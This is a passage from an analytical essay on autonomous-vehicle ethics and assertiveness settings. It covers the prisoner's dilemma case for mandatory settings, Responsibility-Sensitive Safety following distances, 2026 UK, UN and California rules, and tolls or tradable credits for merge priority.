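Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that users would be better off if they could not choose their car's ethics setting. Bracanović summarises their reasoning in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. Some people would at first choose a moral setting, which sacrifices the passenger to save a greater number of others. They would then realise that owners with selfish settings were taking advantage of them, and switch to selfish settings too. Eventually nobody would be willing to sacrifice themselves, and more people would die. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every manufacturer to program its cars to minimise harm to everyone affected.

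An example with invented numbers shows why this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each unavoidable crash, a car must either sacrifice its only passenger or kill two people outside it. Each year, Ruth has a one-in-a-million chance of being the passenger and a two-in-a-million chance of being one of the other two. The table gives her yearly risk of death, in chances per million:

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
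|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's car minimises deaths** | 1 | 3 |
| **Ruth's car protects her** | 0 | 2 |

The selfish setting lowers Ruth's risk by one in a million whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is two in a million instead of one. Ruth therefore has a selfish reason to vote for a rule that takes the choice away from everyone, including her.

Surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan suggest that people feel this conflict. The student essay *Mandatory Ethics Settings for the Greater Good* quotes some of the figures. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people's median rating of how likely they were to buy a car was 19 if it would sacrifice them and a relative for the greater good, and 50 if it protected its passengers.

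The argument is weaker for a merge where both cars lose a lot if neither yields. In the game of chicken, which models this case, owners stop raising their settings once about a quarter of cars push ahead, so considerate owners don't all switch. A rule could still prevent the losses from clashes, but "minimise harm" doesn't determine which of two similar cars should go first. If both defer, they may both miss the gap, as in the simulations by Geary and colleagues.

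A more useful rule would set who goes first, such as the car nearer the gap. In a game of chicken, drivers would have a reason to follow this rule even without a penalty for breaking it.

If reliable braking makes clashes mild enough, however, the merge becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller's argument applies in full. A custom about who goes first would break down, because each car gains by pressing even when the other has priority. The case for a binding rule therefore gets stronger as collision avoidance improves.

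Critics of a mandatory setting appeal to autonomy. Bracanović cites a German government commission, which warned that the state would act "in a very paternalistic manner" if it prescribed the correct choice between lives. Bracanović adds that such a rule treats the people it sacrifices merely as means, and that a majority vote wouldn't make this right. Bracanović would program cars with no rule for choosing one life over another.

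These objections are much weaker at a merge. Making Omar wait three seconds doesn't sacrifice him, and traffic law already determines who goes first at junctions. A carmaker can't avoid the decision either, because a car needs some rule for merging. The more serious problem is that a single rule treats someone rushing to hospital the same as someone going to the cinema. The state could allow exceptions, but it would have to check who qualified.

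Regulators could enforce a single rule by inspecting the software before a car goes on sale. Owners might then install modified software. They could also drive manually, since the rule applies only to the car's software.

### Choice within a safe distance

A compromise is to fix a minimum standard of safety and let users choose anything above it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, is one way to define that minimum. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They start from five rules of ordinary good driving:

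1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another car.
3. Wait for others to yield, even when you have priority.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless that would cause a different one.

They then turn these into mathematics. For the first rule, they imagine that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it has had time to respond, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The distance it needs in order to stop safely is

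d = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead. The response time is r, and a is the maximum acceleration of the car behind during that time. The car behind then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the car ahead at most B. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the braking distance of the car ahead, which the formula subtracts because that car moves forward while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

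Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for r, and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, the distance is 6 + 0.1 + 53.0 − 25 = 34.1 metres. Changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Minimum distance at 72 km/h |
|---|---|
| Sample values | 34.1 m |
| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 16.5 m |
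| The car behind takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 59.1 m |

The parameters therefore work as an assertiveness setting. At this speed, the desired gaps in the traffic simulations were 21 metres for the aggressive driver, 32 metres for the normal driver and 40 metres for the timid driver. With the sample values, the rule would allow only the timid driver's gap, though the normal driver's would fall just short of the minimum.

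Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. A carmaker could then offer profiles that differ in speed, comfort and following distance, as long as no profile went below the minimum.

The model lets a careful car change lanes even if other drivers have to adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car that waited until nobody had to adjust would block traffic.

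RSS is designed to prevent crashes, though, and a car can keep a safe distance while still taking every gap it can. The rules might even encourage this, because drivers who trust the cars not to collide have less reason to yield, as the robot-car experiments showed. Hasuo points out that liability for a crash can be assigned to whoever broke the rules. But if a careful car brakes in time for someone who cuts in, there is no crash to assign liability for.

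A second limit could address this by restricting how little weight a car gives to other people's delays. The ethical knob's x can express such a limit. Take the merge in which a clash costs only 8, and suppose that every owner chooses the highest x allowed:

| Highest x allowed | Cars that press | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 4.75 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 2.75 |
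| 0.9 or more | 100% | 1 |

A limit of 0.6 would prevent nearly all of the loss while still letting owners favour themselves somewhat. But it would have to be enforced, because if everyone else kept to 0.6, an owner who evaded the limit and always pressed would average 7.75 instead of 4.75.

Regulators would have to enforce both limits by testing cars and inspecting their records. One way around the distance rule is to overstate a car's braking. Claiming 6 m/s² for a car that manages only 4 would halve its required distance. Regulators should also limit the car's behaviour rather than scale down the figure the owner enters, because owners could enter a larger figure to compensate, as users of capped bidding agents can.

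### What the law now implies for a setting that breaks it

Governments have so far concentrated on illegal driving, as NHTSA did when it had Tesla remove a feature that let its cars roll through stop signs. Newer rules for cars that drive without human supervision mostly rule out settings that break traffic law.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human monitoring it. In June 2026 the government published ten draft safety principles to guide that decision, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The first is to obey the Highway Code and traffic law, including speed limits. Under others, self-driving cars should behave predictably and should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. The overall standard is that of a careful and competent human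 driver, and the government decided against a numerical target.

A company could hardly get authorisation for a profile that routinely drove above the speed limit. The regulated body behind the car would be responsible for following the principles, so offering the choice to a passenger wouldn't excuse the company. The principles are not yet final. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government planned to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

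International rules take a similar approach. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved rules for automated driving that require a car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their cars obey traffic rules in simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. They must also monitor their cars in use and equip them to record safety data. If that data included the active profile, investigators could compare profiles.

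The forum approved two texts, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation. The UN Regulation is still a draft as of December 2026. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July.

Neither text seems likely to settle how assertively a car may drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft global regulation forbids cars from causing collisions but sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A regulator who wanted a minimum following distance like the one in RSS would have to choose the numbers separately.

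California has added a penalty for driverless cars that break traffic laws. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when they see an alleged violation. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to pass the notice on to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer judged the driving dangerous.

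The department then investigates. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (The Washington Times, 2026). It can also limit a fleet's size, location or speed (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A robotaxi company that let its riders choose a law-breaking profile would therefore risk its permit. Contissa and colleagues proposed something similar for a knob that allows illegal choices.

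Tesla has different incentives with its supervised system, because the person at the wheel gets the speeding ticket. A company that wants to sell an aggressive profile therefore has a reason to keep requiring supervision.

The new rules also barely cover a car that keeps taking gaps legally. The British draft comes closest to doing so because it refers to the Highway Code, under which drivers joining a motorway should give priority to traffic already on it. Ruth's car might breach this guidance by forcing Omar's to brake on the main road. But if Omar's car speeds up to shut hers out, an officer would have trouble telling this from ordinary driving.

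Regulators also have a reason not to demand too much caution. One respondent to an earlier British call for evidence warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around overly cautious automated cars.

### Paying to go first

If the setting is free, every owner can claim to be in a hurry. Charging for it would make owners pay for the delay they cause, including to the cars behind.

Suppose that taking a gap saves Ruth 5 seconds but delays ten other drivers by 2 seconds each. If everyone's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent a second, she gains 2.5 cents and the others lose 10 cents. If she had to pay a 10-cent toll to take the gap, she would normally wait. On a morning when she might miss a flight, each second could be worth 3 cents to her. The gap would then be worth 15 cents, so she would pay the toll, and nobody would have to check whether she was in a hurry.

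Tradable credits are another way to set a price. A road authority could give every driver the same number of credits each week and charge one credit for going first. Drivers who had run out could wait or buy more from others. Because the authority fixes the supply, drivers can't claim priority more and more often, as they can with a free setting. If more drivers want priority, the price of a credit rises.

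The main objection is fairness. How much people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need. Omar might be late for a shift and unable to spare more than 8 cents, while Ruth pays 10 cents to arrive early at the gym. Ruth would go first, even though the delay would hurt Omar more. Over time, people with little money would do most of the waiting.

Sharing the revenue equally would help. If 100 drivers used the road and 20 of them paid the toll each day, the authority would collect $2, or 2 cents per driver, which equals the average cost of the delays in the example. But drivers who use the busiest merges would lose more than they got back, and 2 cents would not compensate someone who loses a shift.

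An authority could instead forbid people to sell credits, so that rich people couldn't buy extra priority. Everyone would have to save their credits for their own most urgent trips. This would be fairer between rich and poor, but a nurse who is often called out to emergencies couldn't buy more, and someone who is never in a hurry would have credits they couldn't use. Exempting certain jobs would bring back the problem of checking who qualifies.

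As with fair queueing, the system needs control of the bottleneck. Some on-ramps have traffic lights that release cars one at a time, and an authority could use them to let paying cars go first. At an ordinary merge, cars would have to signal that they had paid and rely on others to let them in. The authority would also need cameras or the cars' own records to catch drivers who pushed in without paying.

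Users could also exploit how the authority hands out credits. If each car received an allowance, a household could register an old car it hardly used to get more credits. If yielding earned credits, an owner could send an empty self-driving car to a busy merge to yield all day, adding to the traffic the scheme was meant to reduce.
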